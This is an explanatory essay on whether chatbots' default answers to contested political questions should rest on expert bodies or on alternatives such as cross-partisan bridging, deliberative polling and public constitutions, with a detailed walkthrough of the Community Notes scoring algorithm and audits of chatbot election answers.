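# Cross-Partisan Agreement, Deliberation and Public Constitutions as Alternatives to Expert Authority in AI Answers

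## Whose authority a chatbot's default answer rests on

People now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini political questions that they once took to a newspaper, a search engine or a friend. Often neither the user nor the operator (the company that built the app around the AI model) indicates which sources to trust or which side to take. The answer the system gives in that case is its answer default. On contested questions, where large groups of people disagree about facts, values or both, the default usually rests on expert bodies: scientific academies, health agencies, courts, universities, professional fact-checkers and established news media. Researchers, AI developers, journalists and, since 2025, the United States government disagree about whether it should.

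Birthright citizenship makes anyone born in the United States a citizen. One defender of the rule asked on Reddit, about a child who has grown up in the country, "how is it justifiable to tell them they are not a citizen?" In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) put this and similar questions to five AI models and showed the replies to Americans on both sides of the issue.

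Anyone answering a question about birthright citizenship has to decide whether it is about constitutional law or fairness to a child. Courts and law professors are the natural sources on the law, but it is not obvious who the natural sources on fairness are. They also have to decide how much space, if any, to give the case for ending the rule, and whether to finish with a verdict. One participant who read a default reply from Claude on this issue complained that it called the opposing view "deeply difficult to defend". A supporter of birthright citizenship could easily take that phrase as a fair summary, but in using it Claude judged what counts as settled on an issue that divides the American public.

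Fox News' *Conservatives say AI chatbots are being weaponized with left-wing media bias* describes a case in which the choice of sources is easier to see. The channel had run a story about vulgar posts on the deleted Reddit account of Graham Platner, a Democratic Senate candidate in Maine, and it then reported what chatbots gave as the latest major developments involving him. Gemini led with a magazine cover, his likely nomination, a favourable poll and his endorsements. It mentioned "scrutiny" of his background and online past only after these, and the reply cited a short CNN video. ChatGPT reached the posts in its fourth bullet point and presented them mainly as material for Republican attack ads. Fox News has a stake in the matter, since the missing story was its own, and one question about one candidate proves little about defaults in general. But the replies illustrate how much judgment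 can go into ordering the items and choosing the outlet, even if every sentence is accurate.

### How defaults arise

A chatbot's answer on birthright citizenship comes from several stages of development rather than from someone at the AI company writing it, and each stage favours some sources and views over others.

In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. *Consensus machines*, an article on the climate science website Skeptical Science, describes how this gives common and consistent answers a high starting probability and rare or newly emerging ones a low one. The frequency of a claim is decent evidence that it is true when many people have checked it independently, but poor evidence when many people have repeated a single source. People who write for a living are probably also overrepresented in this text.

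In post-training, people rate candidate replies and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. According to Skeptical Science, this tends to reduce many plausible replies to one safe and helpful reply, which pushes the model further towards consensus views. *Who Would AI Vote For?*, an opinion piece in The European Conservative, argues that raters make normative judgments when they decide which answers are appropriate. It cites research from a 2024 computational linguistics conference in which raters' politics, education, age and cultural background influenced their evaluations, and concludes that the model will amplify the raters' worldview if they share one. Whether they do may differ from one developer to the next.

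Developers also write rules of behaviour. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes two ways of applying them. One is the system prompt, instructions that the model receives before any conversation on Claude.ai. The other is character training, which uses reinforcement learning to reward replies that come closer to a written list of traits, such as answering so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Under one rule, Claude should try to represent several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus".

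The rule's effect depends heavily on whose consensus counts, since law professors might agree on a point that divides voters evenly, or the other way around. Such a rule leaves the choice of authority to whoever judges that a consensus exists. It describes the default on Anthropic's own platforms, and businesses that build on Claude through the company's programming interface may set other standards.

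Finally, many systems retrieve passages from an index of papers, documents and web pages before they answer, and the model uses those passages to write its reply. Whoever ranks the index, or tells the model which kinds of source to prefer, therefore decides much of what the answer will contain.

A model can give answers other than its default. Stray and colleagues had GPT 5.4 write four replies to every prompt: its default, an argument for each side, and a balanced version with a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence on the tradeoffs. A user who asks for the evidence against a view will also get a different answer than a user who asks what is true. The default matters because people get it when they do not know to ask for another answer.

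### The class-capture complaint

Critics object that the neutral-sounding default reflects the outlook of one class, mainly university-educated professionals. Class capture here means that a supposedly neutral procedure carries the views of a single social class.

The sociologist Musa al-Gharbi has given the most developed account of this class, though he writes about institutions, not chatbots. He calls its members "symbolic capitalists". They work in fields such as science, education, media, law, consulting and administration, and deal in data, ideas, rhetoric and images rather than physical goods and services. His *Meet the Symbolic Capitalists* borrows from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu the idea that prestige and recognition are a form of capital that a person can accumulate and convert into income or power. One variety, academic capital, consists in getting others to defer to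 one's judgment because of one's special knowledge or credentials. Bourdieu held that such power works best when neither those who wield it nor those who yield to it recognise it as power. Critics of AI find this idea useful because a reply that opens with "experts agree" encourages readers to defer, and those who take it for plain information will not notice that it does.

*Two Cheers for Symbolic Capitalists* (al-Gharbi, 2024) gives the complaint a history. Al-Gharbi argues that these professions won their pay and autonomy by promising that "disinterested experts" would settle disputes by reason and evidence, for the common good. He thinks they have not kept that promise. He says journalists come from relatively affluent urban and suburban areas and have something close to an ideological monoculture, while professors come from "a narrow and idiosyncratic slice of society". He counts himself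 among these professionals, and he denies that they are a class in the strict sense, because a tenured professor and a lecturer on a short contract differ so much in pay and security. The term "class capture" is therefore looser than the sociology behind it.

The complaint is blunter when aimed at AI. The European Conservative describes a system that "speaks with the authority of neutrality" while treating progressive positions as the starting point and scepticism about mass migration or appeals to religious morality as sensitive. David Bozell, president of the right-leaning Media Research Center, told Fox News that Silicon Valley's new products "can no longer be considered neutral".

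Some supporters of expert authority describe chatbots in much the same way. The writer Dan Williams calls large language models a "technocratising force" that will "shift influence back towards expert opinion", after two decades in which social media did the opposite. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes him with approval and adds that a return to expert opinion would be welcome. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* excerpts a column in which John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* contrasts media that amplify anti-establishment voices with those, such as radio and television, that gave elites and experts a monopoly. His headline suggests that AI may belong with the second group. The two camps largely agree about where chatbots get their authority but disagree about whether that is good.

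Evidence about class is thin. Most tests of chatbots measure lean between left and right, which differs from a class outlook. Rama and Airoldi (2025), in *The sociocultural roots of artificial conversations*, note that research on AI bias has given far less attention to class than to race or gender. They conducted 39 interviews with ChatGPT, Gemini and Replika, asking each chatbot to play characters such as a professor, a construction worker and a hairdresser, and found regular class patterns in the tastes and lifestyles the chatbots gave these characters. This finding is suggestive, but it concerns invented personas and does not show that a default answer about tariffs or vaccines reflects a professional's view of the world.

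Al-Gharbi observes that Fox News and Newsmax operate from the same cities as their mainstream rivals, hire reporters from similar backgrounds and cover the same kinds of story with a different slant. If he is right, a developer who responded to the Media Research Center by adding conservative outlets to the search index might correct a partisan tilt but still rely on journalists from the same social class.

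### Three claims in one complaint

The complaint runs together three claims, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence at all for the others.

The claim that experts are wrong is about accuracy, so in principle anyone can check it. Al-Gharbi mostly does not make this claim. He describes mainstream media as "generally reliable" and doubts that good substitutes for universities exist. Others do make it, sometimes with examples that support the opposite conclusion. The Media Research Center reported that in January ChatGPT denied that anyone named Charlie Kirk had been assassinated. A gunman had killed Kirk, a conservative activist, in September 2025, and the established press had covered the killing at length. The error was the model's, and more deference to expert bodies would have corrected it.

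Experts can also get every fact right and still present a value judgment as a fact. A health agency can estimate how many infections a school closure will prevent, but its credentials do not qualify it to judge whether the closure is worth the lost schooling. Much of the criticism of AI safety rules raises the same problem, since classifying an opinion as harmful is a moral judgment even when the rules are written in technical language.

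The claim that experts are unrepresentative has the clearest support, but it is also the one whose significance people most often overstate. Al-Gharbi told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that symbolic capitalists make up all of the federal judiciary, more than 90 percent of the Senate and about 70 percent of the House. The first figure is true almost by definition, since he counts lawyers as symbolic capitalists. Structural engineers are also unrepresentative, but nobody thinks this makes their bridges unsafe. A narrow background does harm when the job involves weighing one group's interests against another's or deciding which subjects deserve attention. Al-Gharbi makes the second kind of criticism of journalists, arguing that their values and backgrounds shape which stories they pursue and how they tell them.

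### Factual, value and mixed questions

How much each claim matters depends on whether the user has asked a question of fact or of value. Stray and colleagues give "Is climate change occurring?" as an example of the first and "Do you favor carbon taxes?" as an example of the second. The carbon tax question is one of value in the sense that two people could accept all the same climate science and still answer it differently.

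Most political questions mix facts and values. One of the Reddit prompts in the same study reads, "How does raising minimum wage to $15 an hour benefit anyone?" Part of a good answer is economics, such as how many workers would get a raise, how many might lose hours or jobs, and what would happen to prices. Economists disagree about some of this, but they are the right people to debate it. Data can't settle whether the gains of workers who keep their jobs justify the losses of those who don't. The wording also suggests that the raise benefits no one, so a reply has to accept or challenge that premise. The Western Journal's *Washington Post Investigates AI Bias, Finds Every Major Chatbot Is Liberal* relays remarks by the Stanford researcher Andrew Hall, who said that most political questions have no known true answer, so people have to start from the facts and then bring in their own values.

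Stray and colleagues doubt that the layers can be separated so neatly. People's values affect which sources they find credible, and news about a policy's consequences can change what people want. The researchers suspect that most disputes of fact are really disputes about sourcing and interpretation. They are partly right, so classifying a question as factual is itself an exercise of authority. But some answers do not depend on anyone's values, such as whether Charlie Kirk is dead.

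The alternatives to expert authority have their strongest case on pure questions of value, where it is hard to see why an epidemiologist's preference should outrank a bus driver's. Their case is weakest on purely factual questions, since it is just as hard to see why a vote or a measure of popularity should outrank a measurement. Most of what people argue about mixes fact and value, and the real disagreement over whose authority should count is about those mixed questions.

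### Why the question is live

A chatbot's defaults matter partly because they can influence users. Jillian Fisher, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, found that people became more likely to mirror a model's bias after just a few interactions, whatever their party. By most tests, current defaults lean politically, usually somewhat to the left.

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which directs US federal agencies to buy only large language models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual prompts truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", models must be nonpartisan tools, and developers may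 not intentionally encode "partisan or ideological judgments" in their outputs unless the user has prompted those judgments or can readily see them.

That last exception makes the order, in effect, a rule about defaults. A model may argue for any side on request, and the restriction applies only to what it produces unasked. The order covers only federal purchasing, and it states that the government should hesitate to regulate AI models in the private marketplace. It instructs the budget office to let vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations. The word "intentionally" may also exclude a lean that a model picked up from its training text, since such a lean is not obviously anyone's intention. However, a vendor that breaches the terms and fails to correct the breach may have to pay to decommission its system.

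The order distinguishes facts from ideological judgments only by example. Some examples are easy, such as a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in images, which was a plain historical error. Others are harder, because the order also lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it says distort AI output when incorporated, and whether and how far such things exist is at least partly a question for research. Here an official body used the authority of its office to draw the line between fact and value, as critics accuse expert bodies of doing.

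The civil rights advocate Alejandra Montoya-Boyer predicted that the order would have "massive influence in the industry", in remarks The American Bazaar relays from the Associated Press. Stray and colleagues write that AI companies have since reacted by tuning their models against neutrality tests. Some of that work is older than the order, since Anthropic dates its even-handedness traits to early 2024 and its published bias assessments to February 2025. The company also admits that no agreed definition of political bias exists. An unbiased chatbot can't be defined as one that never changes anybody's mind because, as Stray and colleagues point out, such a system would have to hide the facts most likely to change a user's view.

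If neither credentials nor a presidential order can determine what a neutral answer is, perhaps the public can, and there are three proposals for how. Supporters of bridging would rank or select answers by whether people who usually disagree both approve of them, rather than by total approval. Supporters of deliberative polling would use the views that a representative sample of citizens holds after reading balanced briefings, talking in small groups and questioning experts. A collective constitution involves the public at an earlier stage. Members of the public propose and vote on the rules for the AI system's behaviour, and the developer trains the model to follow them.

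## The case for expert bodies as the default

Nobody has the time or training to check more than a small part of what they believe, so people divide the work. Some study tumours, others count ballots, and everyone else mostly trusts their results. A chatbot that bases its answers on health agencies, scientific academies and established news media extends this arrangement, which its users already rely on.

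Expert bodies also have ways of finding their own mistakes, such as peer review, appeal courts and newspaper corrections. The people who run them are publicly known, so a minister can dismiss the head of a health agency and a reader can complain to an editor. Expert bodies also cover most factual questions, including routine ones such as the right dose of paracetamol for a toddler, which no citizens' panel has discussed or needs to discuss. This breadth matters because a default has to cover everything users ask.

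None of this tells people which experts to trust. On contested questions there are often credentialed people on both sides.

### Goldman's five tests

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson could be justified in believing one expert over another when the two disagree. He was responding to the philosopher John Hardwig, who held that a layperson's reliance on experts is necessarily blind. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a field and the skill to find true answers to new questions in it. This definition doesn't include reputation, so a person can be regarded as an expert without being one. The layperson knows too little to check the experts' claims directly, but Goldman lists five other kinds of evidence they might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals and credentials, interests and biases,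 and track records.

Listening to experts argue is of limited help to outsiders, because much of what experts say is "esoteric", meaning that an outsider cannot assess whether it is true. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, an outsider can still infer that the first knows more. But Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give the same impression through polish alone. His warning also applies to chatbots, because they write fluently whether or not they are right.

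The layperson can also count how many experts take each side. Goldman treats credentials as a related kind of agreement, since established members of a field award them to people who have mastered what the field accepts. A chatbot appeals to numbers whenever it reports that most experts agree, and Goldman uses probability theory to work out when such an appeal carries weight. Suppose expert X believes a hypothesis H. The strength of this evidence is the ratio

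P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false).

Learning that a second expert, Y, agrees multiplies this ratio by

P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is false).

If Y follows X blindly, both probabilities in the second ratio are 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. The same is true if Y follows X only 80 percent of the time, provided Y is just as likely to do so when X is wrong. Suppose each expert accepts a true hypothesis 80 percent of the time and a false one 20 percent of the time. One endorsement then multiplies the odds on H by 4, and endorsements from two independent experts multiply them by 16. Adding a thousand blind followers of the first expert leaves the multiplier at 4. Similarly, ten newspapers that ran the same agency report provide about as much evidence as the report alone, even if a chatbot links to all ten.

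In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea. But he denies that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions holds in general, and argues that the formal proof of it relies on an illegitimate assumption.

Laypeople can often get evidence of bias more easily. Goldman cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those with drug company sponsors. A bias shared by a whole field is much harder to detect, and agreement within the field is then little help. Goldman's examples include fields that leave out certain viewpoints and so miss relevant evidence, and fields that oversell their findings to win funding. The first example is close to the class-capture complaint, and it shows why defenders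 of experts can't answer that complaint just by pointing to a consensus.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. His example is a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Only specialists can assess it today, but anyone there on that day will be able to check it. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right probably knows something that others don't. People with proven records can then vouch for those they train or assess, so laypeople can trust many experts whose records they haven't checked.

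But laypeople seldom have experts' track records to hand. Goldman notes that a juror can't leave the courtroom to check how often each expert witness has been right, and he calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* goes further and argues for giving up on the novice/expert problem.

A chatbot user is in some ways worse off than the juror, since they may never learn that a second expert exists. But the developer, unlike the juror, can take its time checking sources' records, funding and independence before deciding which to prefer. Goldman's tests therefore seem more useful as a standard for developers than as advice to users.

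### Election information in 2026

Developers have applied this approach most openly to elections. In October 2026 Prem and Kshirsagar, two Princeton University researchers, surveyed the main AI companies' published election policies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all rely on Democracy Works, a nonprofit that supplies voting information. OpenAI puts the information into ChatGPT's replies, Anthropic has Claude show a banner linking to the nonprofit's TurboVote service, and Google directs users to the organisation. For live results, OpenAI and Google use the Associated Press, while Claude searches the web. According to the survey, OpenAI's approach to candidates and ballot measures includes deferring to state sources. The researchers found no election policy specific to the chatbots of Meta, xAI or Microsoft.

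According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), Democracy Works compiles its information with state and local election officials, who "remain the authority on voting rules and certified results". These sources do well on Goldman's track-record test. Few people can check an Associated Press vote count on election night, but anyone can compare it with the certified result later. The first voter sent to a wrong polling place discovers the error on arrival. Election information should therefore be one of the strongest cases for deferring to expert bodies.

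Chatbots still make many mistakes when answering voters' questions. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) summarises an audit of 151,872 answers from seven AI platforms about 63 battleground races. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* gives the error rates for October. Of the answers about voting logistics, 13.9 percent were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 percent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information on about one in three voting questions, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. When asked how to vote in Michigan's 4th congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones.

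Anthropic objected that the auditors had done part of their testing through its programming interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The auditors replied that they had found similar results in the web version. The ChatGPT figures are also hard to interpret, because some of the October answers may predate OpenAI's October 20 announcement that its Democracy Works integration was live. Prem and Kshirsagar did not test whether the policies work, so nobody has yet shown how much the integrations help. The audit does show that a policy of citing authorities doesn't ensure correct answers, since Michigan had the right deadlines and Claude failed to pass them on.

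The sources also varied with the question. The chatbots tended to cite less trustworthy sites when users asked about attacks on a candidate. When users asked who was winning, all the platforms commonly cited prediction markets, where people bet on the result.

Other studies found higher error rates, though they asked different questions and applied different standards. MundoNow's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026) describes Brennan Center for Justice research in which chatbots rejected election conspiracy theories even when researchers pressed them, but 32.5 percent of the responses contained at least one factual error. Chatbots may handle the famous conspiracy theories better because journalists and officials have refuted them thousands of times, while a county's deadline may appear on only a few pages and change before the next election.

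Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a still worse result from Forum AI, whose researchers judged that 90 percent of election answers failed on accuracy, bias or source selection. Nearly 36 percent contained a factual error. I put much more weight on the second figure, because the first depends on a judgment about which sources are acceptable, which critics of expert authority dispute.

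### A chatbot with a closed list of sources

NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, took deference further in June 2026 with a chatbot that draws only on sources the company has vetted. These roughly 12,000 sources include news sites, state and local governments, think tanks and universities. To count as reliable, a news site must, among other things, correct its errors, avoid deceptive headlines and disclose conflicts of interest. Half the chatbot's revenue is to go to publishers.

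Straight Arrow, a news outlet on the list, asked the chatbot for the day's top story. The chatbot's answer was similar to its rivals' but had ten citations, while Gemini's had two and Copilot's had one. One question isn't enough to tell whether the chatbot's answers are more accurate, and by Goldman's reasoning, ten reports of the same announcement may provide little more evidence than one.

NewsGuard refused to give Straight Arrow the list of included outlets, saying that doing so would give away its intellectual property. This undercuts the argument from accountability, because readers can see who wrote each article in the answer but not which outlets NewsGuard left out. The Trump administration and conservative media have accused the company of bias, and in February 2026 NewsGuard sued the Federal Trade Commission, alleging retaliation for its low ratings of conservative outlets. NewsGuard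 maintains that its criteria are apolitical, but even if they are, users can't check how the company applied them.

### What fact-checkers say crowds cannot do

Meta has moved from fact-checking partnerships to Community Notes in the United States, so professional fact-checkers have had to defend their work against a rival method. Users write notes on misleading posts, and the platform shows a note only if raters with different rating histories find it helpful. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, asked for comments on extending the system to other countries. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, submitted a long list of objections.

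One argument for expert bodies is that crowds don't choose which claims to check by potential harm. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, faces more than 200,000 checkable claims on a given day. Its software cuts these to about 30, and another model estimates which could do the most damage if people believed and acted on them. X used to ask Community Notes writers how harmful a post was, but it dropped the question in 2024.

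Crowds can also be slow. Full Fact cites research by the think tank Demos on the riots that followed the 2024 Southport attack in England, which found that notes appeared an average of 7.8 hours after the post, and 19.8 hours on the day the riots began. On divisive topics, contributors may never reach the required agreement. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found that 74 percent of accurate notes on US election misinformation never reached users. Full Fact adds that note writers rely on professional fact-checks.

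Full Fact has a stake in this dispute, since it does the kind of work that Meta's change threatens. A fair comparison would also need to measure how quickly fact-checkers dealt with the same posts and how many they never reached. Still, delay matters more for a chatbot than for a social network, because a post can circulate without a note, while a chatbot has to answer as soon as the user asks, before any crowd has had time to rate the answer. Full Fact says that nearly all the major models use its fact-checks within hours of publication, sometimes without credit.

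Fact-checkers see some value in crowd-written notes. For *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 fact-checkers between May and September 2025. Participants found the notes useful for simple, low-stakes claims, such as an old photograph presented as new, and as an early sign of which rumours were spreading. One called the system "a good idea that has been badly implemented". Participants wanted professionals to handle complex or dangerous claims.

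Their objection about accountability is the most relevant to chatbots. The participants' organisations have all signed a code that requires them to be open about sources and methods and to correct mistakes. The people who write notes are anonymous or use pseudonyms, so readers can't judge their expertise or motives.

The sample covers organisations operating in 41 countries, but the researchers interviewed only in English and only people who already used generative AI at work. All 29 interviewees had university degrees, so the study cannot show how people without degrees see verification. It also did not measure accuracy, and some other studies have found that crowds come close to fact-checkers in accuracy.

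### When official bodies are wrong

In March 2020 the World Health Organization stated as fact on social media that COVID-19 was not airborne. In July, 239 scientists backed an open letter urging health authorities to recognise airborne spread, and by the end of 2021 the organisation's public guidance described it. A chatbot that deferred to the organisation in spring 2020 would have given its users a confident but wrong answer about how a deadly disease spread.

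Defenders of expert authority reply that correction is part of the method. This is a good point, since the people who pressed for the change were scientists who argued from evidence about how droplets and aerosols move. But a correction in 2021 didn't help someone who asked in April 2020. And when an official body and the experts in its field disagree, as they did here, "trust the experts" doesn't settle what a chatbot should say. The chatbot could at least have reported the agency's position, that qualified critics disputed it, and that the evidence was still thin.

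Sometimes a whole profession is overconfident. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the expertise of mental health professionals was scientifically much in doubt, though the profession values credentials highly. If Dawes was right, a chatbot that chose its sources by credential would have repeated the profession's overconfidence along with its knowledge.

### Questions that expertise does not settle

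These failures concern facts, and better experts or more careful chatbots could in principle reduce them. But nobody can build up a track record on value questions, such as whether a school closure is worth the lost schooling. Goldman's best test depends on claims that anyone can eventually check. A voter who relies on Michigan's election officials for the registration deadline will find out whether they were right, but nothing that happens afterward will show in the same way whether the deadline should be a week later.

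AI companies seem to accept this limit. They defer to officials on deadlines, but on political opinions, Google promises "a range of perspectives" and Anthropic aims for even-handedness.

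## The case for cross-partisan agreement: how Community Notes works

An AI company that promises even-handedness needs a way to tell whether an answer is fair to both sides. Supporters of bridging think the sides themselves should judge, and that an answer passes if people who usually disagree with each other approve of it.

The best-known working example is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter, where volunteers write and rate the notes that appear under misleading posts. The system doesn't answer questions as a chatbot does, but it has run since January 2021. X publishes its code and ratings, so outsiders can study what happens when agreement between opponents replaces an editor's judgment.

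### Why opponents' approval counts for more

*Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) describes social media feeds, search engines, news media and large language models as "attention allocators" because they select what people see from far more than anyone could read. Most feeds rank posts by engagement, meaning clicks, likes, comments and shares. An insult aimed at the other party can get plenty of engagement from one side alone, which gives politicians and others who depend on attention a reason to write insults. Ovadya and Thorburn call this a "bias toward division" and propose changing what the ranking rewards. In their simplest example, an engagement-based feed puts a post near the top if people similar to the user liked it, whatever everyone else thought, while a bridging-based feed puts the post that both parties liked at the top.

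Bridging is meant to increase "mutual understanding and trust across divides", not to make everyone believe the same things. People can gain both without changing their opinions, for instance by learning that their opponents' values are closer to their own than they had assumed. Proponents of bridging admit that their picture of how it might benefit society is speculative, and that researchers still dispute how far digital media cause polarisation.

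Polis, an open-source consultation tool that Taiwan has used for digital policy, applies the idea to political comments. Participants vote on each other's comments, and the software groups people who vote alike and shows how much support each comment has in every group.

The Community Notes team had the narrower aim of getting corrections to people who would believe them. *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview with Baxter, Coleman and colleagues in the magazine Asterisk, traces the project to the end of 2019. At the time, social media companies relied on their own staff or on professional media partners to judge what was misleading. Keith Coleman, who ran the project, says both were too slow and too few, but that the bigger problem was trust: "A lot of people just did not want a tech or media company deciding".

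An opponent's approval of a note carries more information than a supporter's because it is harder to get. Partisans will often approve a note that embarrasses the other side whether or not it is accurate, but loyalty can't explain why they approve a note that corrects their own side. Suppose supporters approve 90 percent of accurate notes and 80 percent of inaccurate ones, while opponents approve 40 percent and 5 percent. By Goldman's ratio for the weight of an endorsement, one supporter's approval multiplies the odds that the note is accurate by 1.125, and one opponent's by 8. It would take about 18 supporters, judging independently, to match one opponent.

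Those numbers are invented, and opponents can share a mistake. But Jay Baxter, the engineer who led work on the algorithm, makes the same argument about real raters. He says people who have disagreed substantially in the past tend to agree on a note only when it is very accurate. He thinks the method "almost works better in a polarized setting". When everybody agrees on a topic, he says, the standard is still fairly high, but raters will accept a note that is not quite as well written or sourced.

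Bridging also doesn't need anyone appointed to judge the notes. In the team's first design, notes showed their writers' names, partly because the team thought it might build on people's credentials as experts. Contributors did not want their names under a tweet from the president, so the team made the notes anonymous, a choice fact-checkers object to. Coleman says the team was surprised that notes were more powerful when they relied on their content and sources rather than on one person's identity.

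Expert bodies still influence Community Notes through the sources that notes cite. According to *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025), notes that cite trustworthy or unbiased sources tend to get higher helpfulness ratings. Citing a health agency can therefore help a note get approved, but only if people on both sides accept the agency as a source. This is probably the most attractive feature of bridging for someone who respects expertise but worries about class capture.

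Finally, outsiders can check the results. X publishes all notes, ratings and contributor data daily, along with the scoring code, so anyone with a capable computer can rerun the scoring. Users of NewsGuard's chatbot can't check its results this way because they can't see which outlets it excludes.

This openness allowed Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) to find a weakness in the method. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, they analyzed 45 million ratings of 365,000 notes from the six months before the 2024 US election. They found that after adjusting for ideology, the algorithm gives careful and careless raters the same influence over a note's score. Their version gives more weight to people whose ratings better track the estimated quality of notes. On heavily rated notes, it needed 26 to 40 percent fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy, measured as closeness to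 the score a note eventually gets because the true scores are unknown.

However, outsiders who find a flaw may not be able to fix it. In 2024 X invited them to suggest alternative scoring methods but was not yet accepting their changes to the core algorithm, which it developed in a separate internal repository. The company still writes the rules, even though no central authority judges individual notes.

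### How the algorithm scores a note

In the pilot, then called Birdwatch, a note needed "helpful" ratings from 84 percent of its raters. A large enough faction can meet such a rule without persuading anyone else. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the algorithm that replaced it. It treats a "helpful" rating as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0, and predicts each one with a formula:

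predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater position × note position)

The overall mean is how readily raters in general call notes helpful, and the rater intercept adjusts for how lenient each rater is. The rater's and note's positions are their places on the viewpoint axis, the main line of disagreement in past ratings. If they are on the same side, their positions have the same sign, so the product is positive and raises the predicted rating, while a rater and note on opposite sides have a negative product, which lowers it.

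The note intercept measures how much better people rated the note than would be expected from their leniency and their side. Community Notes uses this number alone to decide whether to show the note.

The program infers where raters fall on the axis from their ratings alone, without being told who is conservative or liberal. It starts with a huge table of raters and notes, most of it blank because each person rates only a few notes. It then adjusts all the terms together in small steps to bring the predictions closer to the actual ratings, a method statisticians call matrix factorization. People who rate the same notes in the same way end up close together on the axis. In the United States the axis largely matches left and right, but Goyal and colleagues point out that which side gets the plus sign is arbitrary.

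The original algorithm uses only one axis. When Wojcik and colleagues added a second, the prediction error fell only from 0.076 to 0.073. This may be because American politics is largely one-dimensional. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which a single dimension explains over 83 percent of the variation in congressional votes. But with only one axis, the algorithm can't detect a disagreement that cuts across it, such as one between graduates and non-graduates within each party.

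### Why the intercepts carry a heavier penalty

With so few ratings per note (in the pilot, the median was four), a program that only tried to fit the data would treat many coincidences as patterns. Wojcik and colleagues therefore penalise large values. The program looks for the terms that minimise

sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (sum of squared intercepts) + 0.03 × (sum of squared positions).

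The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on positions. To see why, suppose that only people at +1 on the axis have rated a note, that they all gave it 1.0, and that the overall mean is 0.4. Rater intercepts aside, the extra 0.6 could come from a high note intercept, which would mean the note is good, or from a high note position, which would mean it appeals to that side. The ratings fit both explanations equally well.

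If the penalties were equal, the total penalty would be lowest with 0.3 assigned to both the position and the intercept. Under the actual penalties, the program assigns 0.5 to the position and only 0.1 to the intercept. In effect, it treats one-sided praise as partisan until people from the other side praise the note too. Wojcik and colleagues chose this deliberately, because they thought showing a bad note would do more damage than failing to show a good one.

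In the 2022 version, a note with an intercept of at least 0.40 gets the status "helpful" and appears under the post. A note with an intercept of −0.08 or below gets the status "not helpful", and any note in between gets "needs more ratings".

The program then repeats the whole procedure with fewer raters. It drops those whose early ratings matched the provisional verdicts less than 66 percent of the time and those who wrote too many poor notes. In the pilot, these filters removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings. They keep out careless and disruptive contributors, but they also exclude people who honestly disagree with most verdicts, so the final result comes from raters who already tended to agree with the provisional one.

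### Two notes compared

An invented example shows how bridging differs from counting votes. It leaves out the penalties and the rater intercepts, sets the overall mean at 0.4, and places every rater at either +1 or −1. Each rating is the average for one side.

| | Rating from the +1 side | Rating from the −1 side | Note position | Note intercept | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | No |
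| Note B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.45 | Yes |

For Note A, the formula has to produce 1.0 for one side and 0.0 for the other:

1.0 = 0.4 + intercept + position
0.0 = 0.4 + intercept − position

Adding the two equations cancels the position and leaves 1.0 = 0.8 + 2 × intercept, so the intercept is 0.1 and the position is 0.5. For Note B, the same steps give 1.7 = 0.8 + 2 × intercept, so the intercept is 0.45 and the position is 0.05. Only Note B passes the threshold of 0.40.

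If Note A's supporters make up 80 percent of the raters, its average rating rises to 0.8, which would win any ordinary majority vote. Its intercept stays at 0.1 because the two equations include how each side rated the note but not how many people are on each side. At 90 percent, Note A averages 0.90 and Note B averages 0.89. The old 84 percent rule would show both notes and rank Note A, the partisan one, slightly higher, while bridging would still show only Note B.

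Most real notes are more like Note A. Wojcik and colleagues found that most notes in the pilot were highly polarised, and that those with the highest intercepts tended to sit near the middle of the axis. The Asterisk interviewer who spoke to Baxter and colleagues had looked through some notes and noticed that polarised ones tended to make broad claims, such as that the 2020 election was decided fairly, while helpful ones made specific claims, such as that a particular statistic was wrong or that a photograph was three years old.

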